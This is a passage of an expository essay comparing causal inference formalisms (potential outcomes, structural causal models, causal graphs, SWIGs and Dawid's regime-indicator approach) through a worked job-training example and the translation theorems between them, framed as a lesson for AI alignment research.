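# What the rivalry between causal inference formalisms teaches AI alignment about competing frameworks

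## Three ways to write down one causal question

Causal inference is the study of the effects of actions, such as what would happen to patients who took a drug or workers who took a training course. Since the 1970s, statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists have built several formalisms for it. A formalism, or framework, is a mathematical language with its own basic objects for stating a field's questions, assumptions and results. The best known are the potential outcomes of the statistician Donald Rubin and the structural models and graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and researchers have argued for decades over which to use. Their argument is a well-documented example of the general problem of what a field should do when its ideas are spread across formalisms that do not fit together.

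AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, faces this question now. Alignment researchers write about reward functions, games between a person and a machine, and causal models of a network's inner workings. Someone who reads a theorem in one of these languages often cannot tell whether it holds in another.

Causal inference is further along. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, who work in statistics, economics, public policy and computer science, describe potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs as "closely related approaches, or languages" in *Challenges in Statistics* (2025). One small question can illustrate all three.

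### A job-training programme

The question, from Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*, is whether a job-training programme helps people find work. A=1 means that a person enrols and A=0 that they do not, Y=1 that they later have a job, and L=1 that they have more prior education. If half of the population has L=1, and 80% of that half enrol compared with 20% of the rest, the figures for a thousand people might look like this:

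| Prior education | Training | People | Employed | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More (L=1) | Trained | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| More (L=1) | Untrained | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Less (L=0) | Trained | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Less (L=0) | Untrained | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

Of the 500 trained people, 230 have jobs (0.46), compared with 120 of the 500 untrained people (0.24), so the crude difference is 0.22. But among people with the same level of education, the employment rate is only 0.10 higher for the trained. The other 0.12 is confounding, a difference between treated and untreated groups that arises from common causes of treatment and outcome. The common cause here is education. The share of people with more education is 0.8 among the trained and 0.2 among the untrained, a gap of 0.6. Their employment rate is 0.2 higher than that of people with less education, whether or not they train, and multiplying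 0.6 by 0.2 gives the 0.12.

A ministry would want to know the average causal effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone trained minus the mean outcome if no one did. The table alone is not enough to show that this effect is 0.10. The course could be useless, and at each level of education the people who enrol could be more driven than those who don't, finding work 10 percentage points more often with or without the course. The table would then be the same, but the average causal effect would be zero.

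A larger sample would not help to tell these two worlds apart, because the problem is one of identification. A causal quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the distribution of the observed data, given stated assumptions. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives the standard way to prove that a quantity is not identifiable: produce two models that match on everything observable but differ in the effect. The world where the course is useless and the world where it is useful are such a pair. Some assumption has to exclude the world of the driven enrollees, and each formalism expresses that assumption differently.

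### Potential outcomes

In the first language, every person has two outcomes. Y(1) is the value Y would take if that person trained, and Y(0) is the value it would take if they did not. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the course on that person. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either trains or does not, so at least one of the two values is always missing. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The average causal effect over many people, which is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), is easier to estimate.

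Even without confounding, connecting these quantities with the table takes two assumptions. The first, consistency, is that the outcome of a person who trained is that person's Y(1), and the outcome of a person who did not is that person's Y(0). Consistency fails when the treatment is vague. Wang and colleagues mention the effect of obesity on heart disease as the classic case. People reach a given body mass index in many ways, so there may be no single outcome that a person would have had at a lower one. The second assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people train. A large programme could easily violate it if its graduates took jobs that untrained people would otherwise have had.

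The assumption that deals with confounding is ignorability, which means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes within levels of the measured covariates. In the example, it implies that the 400 educated people who enrolled would have found work at a rate of 0.4 if they had not enrolled, the same rate as the 100 educated people who stayed away. The driven enrollees violate this assumption, because 50% of them would have found work regardless. Assigning places by lottery would make ignorability true by design. Without a lottery, it is a judgement about people's reasons for enrolling, and we cannot check it from the data because the outcomes we would need are missing.

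Assuming ignorability and positivity (both choices occur at each level of education), the derivation takes three lines. The sums are over the two values l of L.

E(Y(1)) = Σ P(L=l) E(Y(1) | L=l)

= Σ P(L=l) E(Y(1) | A=1, L=l), by ignorability

= Σ P(L=l) E(Y | A=1, L=l), by consistency

The last line contains only quantities from the table. It gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 for a fully trained population, and the same steps for Y(0) give 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The average causal effect is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

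Epidemiologists call this calculation standardisation. It uses the same four employment rates as the crude comparison and differs only in the weights. The crude rate for the trained weights each education level by its share among the trained, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. Standardisation weights the rates in both groups by each level's share of the whole population, so the trained and the untrained no longer differ in education.

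### Structural causal models

The second language starts from how the data come about. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable from its direct causes and an error term. The error stands for everything else that matters to that variable. For the training programme the general form is

L = f_L(e_L), A = f_A(L, e_A), Y = f_Y(L, A, e_Y).

An analyst normally leaves the functions unspecified, but a concrete version makes the mechanics easier to see. Let the three errors be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let each variable be 0 unless its rule makes it 1:

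L = 1 if e_L is below 0.5

A = 1 if e_A is below 0.2 + 0.6L

Y = 1 if e_Y is below 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.2L

These rules reproduce the table on average, but so would an ordinary regression of the same shape. Calling the equations structural adds a claim about what happens when someone intervenes. To model sending everyone on the course, we replace the equation for A with A=1 and leave the other two alone. Pearl writes this as do(A=1). (Robins had written g=a for the same operation in 1986, and Pearl's 1995 paper uses set(x).) Under the equation for Y, a person is now employed if e_Y is below 0.3 + 0.2L, so the employment rate is 0.5 for people with more education and 0.3 for the rest. Each group is still half of the population because the equation for L is unchanged, so the mean is 0.40. With A=0 the mean is 0.30, so the effect is again 0.10.

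Looking up the people who happened to enrol leaves the equation for A unchanged, and under that equation educated people enrol four times as often as others. Replacing the equation removes this dependence of enrolment on education, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.22 and 0.10.

Assuming independent errors serves the same purpose here as assuming ignorability did before. A person's drive would be part of both e_A and e_Y and would make them dependent, so an analyst who assumes independence has ruled out the scenario of the driven enrollees. Cinelli and colleagues note that independent errors imply ignorability. This is because, once L is fixed, enrolment varies only with e_A, and the potential outcome Y(a) varies only with e_Y, since Y(a) is what the last equation returns when a replaces A. The equivalence theorems between the two languages also start from that substitution.

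The model also requires autonomy, the assumption that replacing one equation leaves the others unchanged. This can easily be doubted. People whom an agency sends on a course may learn less than volunteers, in which case the equation for Y changes when the agency intervenes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this kind of objection to the large macroeconomic models of the time, whose equations shifted when policy did. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, answers that the fault lies with the question. If compulsion has side effects, the analyst should add them to the model and ask for the effect of compulsion instead of the effect of do(A=1). This seems logically right, but it requires the analyst to know the side effects beforehand, which was much of what worried the critics.

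### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, whose arrows stand for possible direct causal effects. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The graph for the programme has three arrows: L → A, L → Y and A → Y. Including an arrow is a weak claim, since it only allows for an effect. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that there is no direct effect, and leaving out an unmeasured variable is a strong claim that it is not a common cause of two variables in the graph. To represent the driven enrollees, the analyst would need to add a fourth node with arrows into both A and Y.

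Graphs turn questions about confounding into questions about paths. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The path A → Y carries the effect of training. The path A ← L → Y also associates A with Y, because educated people are more likely both to enrol and to find work, but this association is not an effect of training. A path that begins with an arrow into the treatment, as this one does, is called a backdoor path.

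Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who share its value. This blocks a path if the variable is in the middle of a chain, as in X → M → Z, or at the top of a fork, as in X ← M → Z. A collider is a variable caused by two others, as in X → M ← Z. A path through a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its effects unblocks it. When a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given that set.

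Suppose the employment office keeps a file on everyone who either took the course or found a job. Presence in the file is a collider because arrows from both A and Y point to it. The file covers 620 of the thousand people: the 500 who trained and the 120 untrained people who found jobs. Within it, the employment rate is 0.46 for the trained and 1.00 for the untrained, because untrained people without jobs are left out. The course therefore appears to harm people's job prospects. Even a course with no effect, with places assigned by coin toss, would look harmful in such a file. Restricting the analysis to the file adjusts for a collider, and this creates an association that reflects only the rule for who is included.

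Pearl's backdoor criterion sums up which variables will do. A set of variables satisfies it for the effect of A on Y if

1. no variable in the set is a descendant of A, that is, something A affects directly or through other variables, and
2. the set blocks every path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A.

The first condition excludes the office file. It also excludes any variable through which the course has its effect, such as interview skills, because adjusting for those would remove part of that effect. Education meets both conditions. The empty set fails the second, and an analyst who adjusts for nothing gets 0.22.

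To get from the graph to a number, write the joint distribution as one factor per variable, each conditional on the variable's direct causes:

P(L, A, Y) = P(L) P(A | L) P(Y | A, L)

An intervention on A removes the arrow into A. In the formula it removes the factor P(A | L) and fixes A at the chosen value, on the assumption that the other factors stay as they were, which is the graphical counterpart of autonomy. What remains is the truncated factorisation:

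P(L, Y | do(A=a)) = P(L) P(Y | A=a, L)

Summing over the two levels of education gives

P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ P(L=l) P(Y | A=a, L=l)

The probability of a job is 0.40 for a=1 and 0.30 for a=0, and the difference is 0.10 once more.

The directions of the arrows come from knowledge about the world. A graph with A → L in place of L → A would fit the same thousand people equally well, because neither graph implies any independence that the data could contradict. If L were a certificate that most people earn on the course, rather than prior education, there would be no backdoor path, the certificate would be part of how the course affects the outcome, and the right answer from the same table would be 0.22.

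A graph saves little work when there are only three variables. Its advantage grows with the number of variables, because the backdoor criterion replaces judgements about hypothetical outcomes with a mechanical check. Pearl opened the 1995 paper with farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms to raise oat yields. The diagram has seven variables, and two of them, last year's eelworm population and the number of birds and other predators, are unmeasured. The effect of fumigation on yield is still identifiable, but it would not be if some unmeasured factor affected both the yield and the eelworm population at the end of the season. Few people could see either fact by thinking about potential yields directly.

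### One formula under several names

All three derivations end in the same expression:

Σ P(L=l) E(Y | A=1, L=l) − Σ P(L=l) E(Y | A=0, L=l)

The three approaches differ in how much they assume. Ignorability concerns only the effect of training on employment, while the equations with independent errors and the graph without hidden common causes cover every effect in the system. The equations and the graph therefore also commit the analyst to a figure for the effect of education (0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26 in the example), even if nobody asked for one. Someone who trusts the comparison of enrollees and non-enrollees, but not the comparison of more and less educated people, can state exactly that with potential outcomes and would find it harder to do so with the equations or the graph.

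The expression is a special case of the g-formula, which James Robins, a physician by training, published in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest in causation to workers' compensation cases, in which he had to testify whether chemicals at work had more likely than not caused a death or an illness. Most biostatisticians then believed that only randomised trials could answer such a question, but it would have been unethical to run a trial with poisons.

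Occupational data also pose a problem that the training example lacks. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, and leaving ends their exposure. Leaving work therefore predicts both later exposure and death, which makes it a confounder. But earlier exposure may have caused the illness, which makes leaving work a consequence of the exposure as well. An analyst who ignores it is left with confounding, and one who adjusts for it in the usual way removes part of the effect, so the standard methods could understate the harm either way. Robins's solution handles treatment in stages. With a first treatment a₁, a measurement l taken after it, and a second treatment a₂, the distribution under intervention is

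P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁)

The formula drops the factors for the treatments, because someone now sets the treatments, and keeps every other factor, each of which depends only on what came before it. With one treatment, and L measured before it, this is the truncated factorisation from the training example. Robins applied the method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that exposure increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect the standard methods had failed to detect.

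Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published the formula in 1993 as the manipulation theorem, and reported that Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured it in a seminar in 1991. Pearl arrived at it through structural equations and graphs. Wang and colleagues describe these as independent rediscoveries of Robins's result. Robins is one of Wang's co-authors, so he has an interest in the claim of priority, but Pearl's 1995 paper cites the same page of Robins's 1986 article. Epidemiologists were already using the simplest case of the formula in 1844 to standardise rates.

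Language seems to have been part of the reason. Richardson and Rotnitzky concede that the 1986 paper is hard to read, because Robins lacked formal training in statistics and used nonstandard notation. The work did not appear in a major statistical journal until 1992, after many rejections. We don't know how much sooner other fields would have adopted it if it had used familiar notation.

### Where the languages came from

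The people who built these languages worked in different disciplines, and each had a particular kind of study in mind. Potential outcomes go back to agricultural field trials. In a 1923 Polish paper, translated as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990), Jerzy Neyman gave every crop variety an "unknown potential yield" on every plot. He pictured the yields as balls in urns, with one urn per variety. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls disappear from all the others. Arrows between causes and effects come from genetics, where Sewall Wright set out the method of path coefficients in 1921. Denis and Legerski recount the great controversy over its adoption in *Causal modeling and the origins of path analysis*. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo showed how to predict the result of a policy by changing one equation in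 a system. His example was a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. Rubin, a statistician writing in a journal of educational psychology, extended potential outcomes to data without randomisation in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Robins came from occupational epidemiology in 1986, and Pearl from computer science in 1995. The frameworks share more of their history than the later quarrels would suggest. Pearl traces the do-operator to Haavelmo's altered equation, while the economist Guido Imbens, who works mainly with potential outcomes, counts the same 1943 paper as a forerunner of that framework in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019).

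## What the translation theorems prove

Researchers have disagreed about whether the two formalisms are equivalent, despite their shared history. Pearl wrote in a 2009 textbook that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". Markus, writing in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2021, objected that such a comparison "builds the limitations of SCM [the structural causal model] into the resulting comparison". *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) quotes both remarks and tries to settle the matter with translation theorems. These show how to restate the statements of one formalism in another and under what conditions, and most of the disagreement turns out to be about those conditions.

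### Solving the equations and storing the answers

We can calculate potential outcomes from a structural causal model by holding a person's error terms fixed, replacing the equation for the treatment, and solving the resulting equations.

Under the three rules for the training programme, a woman with e_L = 0.3, e_A = 0.9 and e_Y = 0.45 has more education, because 0.3 is below 0.5. She does not enrol, because 0.9 is not below 0.8, and she has no job, because 0.45 is not below 0.4. If we replace the equation for A with A=1, her threshold for employment rises to 0.5 and she finds work. So Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 for her. We can also set education and training together, which gives Y(l,a) = f_Y(l, a, e_Y). The simpler Y(a) then equals Y(L,a), where L is the person's actual level of education.

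Leaving a variable out of an equation also translates into a statement about potential outcomes. Suppose the agency offers places by lottery, and the offer Z appears in the equation for A but not in the equation for Y. Then Y(z,a) = Y(a), so the offer doesn't affect a person's outcome once their enrolment is fixed. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson worked out the return journey. Their idea is to let each error term be the list of a variable's potential outcomes. Wang and colleagues write it out for binary L and A:

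e_L = L

e_A = (A(0), A(1))

e_Y = (Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0), Y(1,1))

Here A(l) is whether the person would enrol with education l. The structural functions only have to look up the right entry:

L = e_L

A = A(0) if L=0, and A(1) if L=1

Y = Y(0,0) if L=0 and A=0; Y(0,1) if L=0 and A=1; Y(1,0) if L=1 and A=0; Y(1,1) if L=1 and A=1

For the woman above, e_L is 1, e_A is (0,0) because she would not enrol in either case, and e_Y is (0,0,0,1) because she finds work only with both the education and the course. Everyone whose original e_Y lay between 0.4 and 0.5 has that list. Sixteen lists are possible, and the rules for the programme produce five of them. Two people with the same list respond alike to any intervention on their education or training, so using the lists loses nothing that such an intervention could reveal.

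Nothing in the construction makes the three lists independent of one another, so independent errors remain a separate assumption.

The construction also needs A(0) and A(1), which describe whether each person would have enrolled with a different education. The potential-outcomes analysis of the programme never used these. An analyst who has only L, A, Y(0) and Y(1) can still write down a structural model by setting L = e_L and A = e_A and letting Y equal Y(0) or Y(1) according to A. In this model education affects nothing, and dependence among the errors produces every association between education and the other variables. The model still agrees with everything the analyst has defined. Because a structural model is this easy to construct, its existence is not evidence that its arrows are correct.

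Translating a causal graph into equations leaves a similar choice. Wang and colleagues cite a standard lemma that any graph with its probabilities has a matching set of equations with independent errors, and usually more than one. Among educated people in the example, 50% find work if trained and 40% if not. Under the original rule, trained people find work if e_Y is below 0.5 and untrained people if it is below 0.4, so the course helps 10% and harms nobody. Under another rule, trained people could find work if e_Y is 0.5 or more and untrained people if it is below 0.4. The course would then help 50% and harm 40%. Both rules fit the same graph and predict the same result for every experiment, so choosing between them adds an assumption that the graph does not contain.

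### Three rules for potential outcomes

In the late 1990s, Galles and Pearl named three rules that potential outcomes satisfy when they are derived from equations.

*Effectiveness* means that an intervention gives a variable the value it is set to. If the agency sets enrolment to 1, enrolment is 1. The rule seems to fail in trials where people do not take the treatment assigned to them. Ibeling and Icard point out that researchers attribute this to their choice of variable and separate the treatment assigned from the treatment taken. The rule then holds for assignment.

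*Composition* means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Suppose a man would earn a certificate and find a job if the agency sent him on the course. Then he would also find a job if the agency sent him on the course and made sure he got the certificate. In symbols, if W(x) = w and Y(x) = y, then Y(x,w) = y. Without the earlier intervention x, this is the consistency assumption, which says that someone who enrolled by choice would have had the same outcome if the agency had enrolled them.

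*Reversibility* concerns two different variables that may affect each other. If Y(x,w) = y and W(x,y) = w, then Y(x) = y. Suppose fixing the price of a loaf at £2 in one bakery leads a second bakery to charge £3, and fixing it at £3 in the second leads the first to charge £2. Reversibility then implies that the first charges £2 and the second £3 when nobody interferes. The rule fails if each bakery copies the other's price, because any shared price is then a solution. Fixing either price at £2 brings the other to £2, and the same holds for £3, so the rule would require the undisturbed price to be both. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring exactly one solution under every intervention. Models without feedback always meet this requirement, and in them reversibility follows from composition.

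The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proved in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* that these rules are also enough. Together with ordinary logic and the principle that each variable has exactly one value, they let us derive every statement about individual potential outcomes that holds in all structural models with unique solutions, provided the variables take finitely many values. Someone who worries that structural equations bring in hidden commitments about how one person's potential outcomes relate to one another can therefore inspect a short list of rules from which all such commitments follow. The result does not cover commitments about probabilities, such as independent errors.

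### Which Rubin models have equations behind them

Halpern's theorem starts from structural models, while Ibeling and Icard start from what they call a Rubin causal model. It consists of a set of people, a set of variables, a list of potential outcomes with a value for each person, and a probability distribution over the people. The list can be short, because researchers in Rubin's tradition often follow Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" and define outcomes only under interventions that somebody could carry out. A model is full if every variable has a value under every intervention.

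A structural model represents a Rubin model if it gives the same joint probabilities to all the potential outcomes that the Rubin model defines. Ibeling and Icard assume effectiveness and show that a Rubin model has such a representation exactly when it can be extended to a full model that obeys composition and reversibility.

The words "extends to a full model" are needed because a short list can hide a contradiction. Ibeling and Icard give an example with a treatment and a prescription, which also works for a lottery for training places. Everyone enrols if offered a place and stays away otherwise. For some people, the table of potential outcomes has these entries:

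- sent on the course: finds a job
- offered a place and sent on the course: no job
- refused a place and sent on the course: no job

No entry breaks composition, because the table omits how the lottery would have turned out for a person sent on the course. If the person had been offered a place, composition would require the first line to agree with the second, and if not, with the third. The first line agrees with neither, so neither lottery outcome can be added to the table without breaking composition.

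This affects a formula that economists often use. Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 how to estimate the effect of a treatment on the people whom an offer persuades to take it, by dividing the offer's effect on the outcome by its effect on take-up. The usual justification is that the offer never puts anyone off enrolling and affects employment only through enrolment. Suppose the course helps 65% of people and harms 15%, another 10% find work regardless, and the last 10% have the entries above and no job without the course. Both conditions hold. The formula gives 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, but the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is 0.60, because Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0 for the contradictory tenth as well.

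The equality of Y(a) and Y(z,a), which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had introduced as notation, is missing. It follows from composition and the exclusion restriction if we grant that the lottery has some result when A is set. Economists who use the formula therefore seem to rely on a principle of structural models without listing it among their assumptions. The potential-outcomes framework is more general in theory than in some of its best-known applications.

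### Composition failures and causal abstraction

Composition can also fail for a more ordinary reason, when one variable combines quantities with different effects. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of LDL and HDL. Suppose for simplicity that LDL causes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A healthy man has 140 units of LDL and 80 of HDL, 220 in total. A diet that changed these to 180 and 40 would leave his total at 220 but make him ill. If we record only the total, setting his cholesterol to 220 with this diet makes him ill even though it was already 220 and he was healthy, which violates composition. If we record both kinds, there is no violation, because the diet changed his LDL and HDL.

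The example is one of causal abstraction, a relation in which a coarse causal model predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed one. In the version most relevant here, which Ibeling and Icard call constructive, a rule computes each coarse variable from its own cluster of detailed variables, though some detailed variables may belong to no cluster. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if applying these rules to the detailed model's counterfactual probabilities gives those of the coarse model. In the example, LDL and HDL form a cluster and the rule is addition. Researchers have since applied the same relation to the inner workings of neural networks.

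An abstraction can fail when we add interventions to the detailed model. Suppose we add one that holds the man's LDL at 140 and his HDL at 80, and he stays healthy. Both this intervention and the diet count as "set total cholesterol to 220", so the coarse model would have to record him as both healthy and ill under the same intervention. The coarse model was possible only because the detailed model had left out one of the two ways of reaching 220.

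Two assumptions that users of potential outcomes make at the outset are also conditions for a good abstraction. The first is Rubin's requirement that a treatment have no hidden versions with different effects. A study that records only whether people took aspirin merges doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, which is harmless if each person's outcome would be the same at every dose. The second is that one person's outcome does not depend on other people's treatment. In a programme for a thousand people, the full treatment is a list of a thousand assignments, and the analyst can replace it with one person's own entry if the other entries do not affect that person's outcome.

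Ibeling and Icard's main theorem is that every Rubin model that satisfies effectiveness, even if it violates composition or reversibility, is a constructive abstraction of a more detailed Rubin model that a structural model can represent. They prove it by building the detailed model, which has a separate copy of every variable for each intervention and one more for the case of no intervention. Under any intervention, only the copies for that intervention have ordinary values, and the rest are blank. Each variable in the original model takes its value from whichever of its copies is not blank. The violations disappear in the detailed model because the values that conflicted now belong to different variables.

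The theorem's construction works for any table of potential outcomes, so it is not evidence that a particular failure of composition comes from lost detail, and it doesn't help find that detail. For the man with high cholesterol, it would produce "total cholesterol as found" and "total cholesterol as set by the diet", whereas a physiologist would want LDL and HDL. Still, the theorem partly answers Markus. A Rubin model that breaks the structural rules can always be treated as a summary of one that follows them, so it can stay in the comparison.

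### Putting potential outcomes on the graph

The derivations in the previous section used ignorability in one language and the backdoor criterion in another, without proving that the two match. An ordinary causal graph cannot show the match because it has no node for Y(a). In 2013 Richardson and Robins introduced the single-world intervention graph (SWIG), which has such a node.

For the training programme we start from L → A, L → Y and A → Y, and proceed as follows.

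1. Split the treatment node in two. One half, still called A, is the choice the person would make if left alone, and it keeps the incoming arrow from L. The other half, a, is the value that the intervention imposes, and it takes over the outgoing arrow to Y.
2. Relabel everything downstream of a as a potential outcome, so that Y becomes Y(a).

The new graph has the arrows L → A, L → Y(a) and a → Y(a). We read independences off it using d-separation as before, with the extra rule that the fixed node a blocks any path through it. The only path from A to Y(a) is A ← L → Y(a), and adjusting for L blocks it. So A is independent of Y(a) given L, which is ignorability. If an unmeasured trait such as drive affected both enrolment and employment, the path through it would stay open and we could not draw that conclusion.

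Since a stands for either 0 or 1 but never both, Y(0) and Y(1) do not appear on the same graph. This is why the graph is called a single-world intervention graph (SWIG), and it means that a SWIG implies nothing about the two jointly. Statements that link them are cross-world assumptions, which no experiment can test.

SWIGs can also express some quantities that do-notation cannot, such as the effect of the course on the people who chose to take it. Because A and Y(a) are both on the graph, we can write the mean of Y(0) among people with A=1. The graph implies that this equals the employment rate of untrained people at each education level, weighted by the share of trained people at that level, which is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The trained people's actual employment rate is 0.46, so the course raised it by 0.10.

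A SWIG can be much clearer when there are more variables. In his 2009 textbook, Pearl stated that a graph with two treatments did not imply a certain independence involving Y(a,b). Wang and colleagues draw the SWIG and find that the graph does imply it, after one use of consistency. Since Pearl missed this on an ordinary graph, other users probably miss such things more often. Wang and colleagues also report that on a SWIG, the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which turn expressions containing do into ones about observed data, reduce to simpler principles: ordinary conditional independence, substitution, and the fact that causes affect only what lies downstream of them.

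Ibeling and Icard prove that when a structural model has no hidden common causes, its graph adds only two kinds of assumption about potential outcomes to the general rules: exclusion restrictions, which correspond to missing arrows, and independences between potential outcomes, which correspond to missing common causes. The same holds if the variables fall into separate groups, where every pair within a group shares a hidden common cause and no pair across groups does. For other patterns of hidden common causes, they leave open whether a graph has further implications.

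### Dawid's approach without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued for causal inference without potential outcomes. In this decision-theoretic approach, the analyst adds a variable F, the regime indicator, which records who determines the treatment. F is idle when people choose for themselves, and F=0 or F=1 when someone imposes that treatment on everyone. The assumptions are then conditional independences of the usual statistical kind, with F among the variables. For the training programme two of them are enough:

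- L is independent of F, so that imposing the course does not change people's prior education.
- Y is independent of F given A and L, so that among people with the same education and training it makes no difference to employment whether they chose or were sent.

These assumptions give P(Y | F=a) = Σ P(L=l) P(Y | A=a, L=l), where every term on the right comes from the idle regime. This is the standardisation formula again. The driven enrollees violate the second assumption, because people who chose the course would differ from people sent on it.

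Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, grants that the approach is coherent and can do everything that do-notation can, including the analysis of trials in which people fail to comply. It gives up questions about what would have happened to particular people, such as whether someone found work because of the course, and so gives up much of the study of how an effect comes about. Pearl tried a regime indicator in 1993 and soon dropped it. Pearl objects that the data cannot supply the independences involving F. If L were a certificate from the course, for instance, L would depend on F, but the table would look the same. An analyst has to know which way the arrow points before writing the assumption down, and Pearl thinks people store that knowledge as arrows. After 37 years with Dawid's notation, Pearl still cannot tell by looking whether a set of such independences is complete. This may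 be a good reason to begin with a graph, but it does not affect what follows from the independences once someone has stated them.

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, connect Dawid's approach with SWIGs. They start from Dawid's 2021 addition of an intention-to-treat variable, which represents the treatment a person would have taken if left alone. They argue that the theory needs this variable and illustrate why with a story. A maker of dietary supplements finds that its customers have lower cholesterol than other people. It hires a firm to run a randomised trial and tells the firm which result it wants, and the firm adjusts the measuring software until the trial agrees with the earlier finding. Cholesterol is now independent of F given supplement use, just as it would be without confounding. Without the added variable,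 Dawid's language cannot distinguish the honest case from the rigged one.

With it, the two approaches line up:

| SWIG | Dawid's approach |
|---|---|
| A, the choice a person would make if left alone | The intention-to-treat variable |
| The fixed node a | F=a |
| Y(a) | Y when F=a |
| Joint distribution of A and Y(a) | Joint distribution of the intention-to-treat variable and Y when F=a |

The exact match is with Richardson and Robins's reformulation of Dawid's theory, which they describe as essentially equivalent to the original. They drop the variable for the treatment actually received, which the other two variables determine, and state consistency as a separate condition. Consistency becomes a claim about distributions, namely that the proportion of people who would choose the course and then find work is the same whether or not the agency goes on to send everyone.

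Working with distributions also lets Y(0) and Y(1) belong to two separate hypothetical populations, so nobody needs to believe that a single person has both. A statistician who shares Dawid's objection to counterfactuals can therefore use a SWIG without giving up that objection.

### What the theorems take for granted

Each of these results holds for a particular language and a particular class of models, and forgetting either can lead people to claim too much. Galles and Pearl made this mistake in 1998, when they compared structural models with the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. In Lewis's account, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the possible worlds closest to ours where A holds. Galles and Pearl concluded that structural models without feedback add no restrictions to Lewis's account. Their claim was widely accepted, and a version of it was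 in Wikipedia in 2009.

Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that Galles and Pearl's argument did not establish that causal models and Lewis's counterfactual structures are equivalent, though specialists had accepted the equivalence for over a decade. Galles and Pearl had ignored axioms about conditions containing "or", as in "if he had chosen another running mate or spent his money better, he would have won", because their language could not express such conditions. But proving a statement without "or" may require one of those axioms. Halpern showed that the equivalence does hold for models without feedback, if Lewis's structures are restricted to a matching subclass. It fails for models that have feedback but unique solutions, because each account makes some statement valid that the other does not.

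The theorems that use full models also assume that every variable has a value under every intervention, even interventions no one could carry out. Ibeling and Icard call this methodologically important but theoretically inessential, because a structural model can contain extra interventions that the Rubin model leaves out. That seems mathematically right, but someone who thinks that "had this person been born to other parents" has no definite meaning will see less value in a proof that relies on such counterfactuals.

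Above all, both sides must mean the same thing by the probability of a counterfactual. Ibeling and Icard make this a condition before they compare anything, and no theorem could establish it. Holland ties causal statements to something an experimenter might do. Pearl wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides "without seeking phantom interventions on the moon position", and reads arrows as claims about what each variable responds to. The difference matters if, as in the earlier objection to autonomy, people the agency sends on the course learn less than volunteers. A researcher who takes Y(1) to be what would happen if the agency really sent everyone will expect an employment rate below 0.40, while one who takes it to be the solution of the original equation with A=1 will say 0.40. Both can apply every theorem above correctly and still be talking about different quantities.

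## What the frameworks still disagree about

Two analysts can agree on what Y(1) means and still make assumptions of very different strength. Wang and colleagues counted the constraints that ignorability and independent errors each impose, and found that independent errors impose far more, even though both assumptions gave an effect of 0.10 for the training programme.

### Counting the assumptions

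Let education, enrolment and employment each take two values, as before. Seven yes-or-no facts then describe a person: the education level L, the choices A(0) and A(1) the person would make at each level, and the four outcomes Y(l,a). These allow 2⁷ = 128 kinds of person, and the share of each kind describes a population. Since the shares add to one, 127 of them are free, so the unrestricted model has 127 dimensions, and assumptions reduce that number.

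| Assumption | Dimensions left | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 2⁷ − 1 |
| Ignorability | 123 | 127 − 2×2 |
| Joint ignorability | 121 | 127 − 2×3 |
| Independent errors | 19 | 1 + 3 + 15 |

Under ignorability, enrolment is independent of Y(0) and, separately, of Y(1) at each education level. Independence between two binary variables is one equation, so two education levels and two potential outcomes give four constraints.

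The joint form makes enrolment independent of the pair (Y(0), Y(1)). At each education level, enrollees and non-enrollees must then have the same proportions of four groups: those the course helps, those it harms, those who find work either way and those who find work neither way. The four proportions add up to one, so the condition requires three equations per level, or six in all.

With independent errors, L, the two enrolment choices and the four outcomes form three lists that are independent of one another, so we only need to describe each list separately. L needs one number. The enrolment choices have four possible combinations and need three numbers, and the outcomes have sixteen and need fifteen. The four outcomes may still depend on one another in any way.

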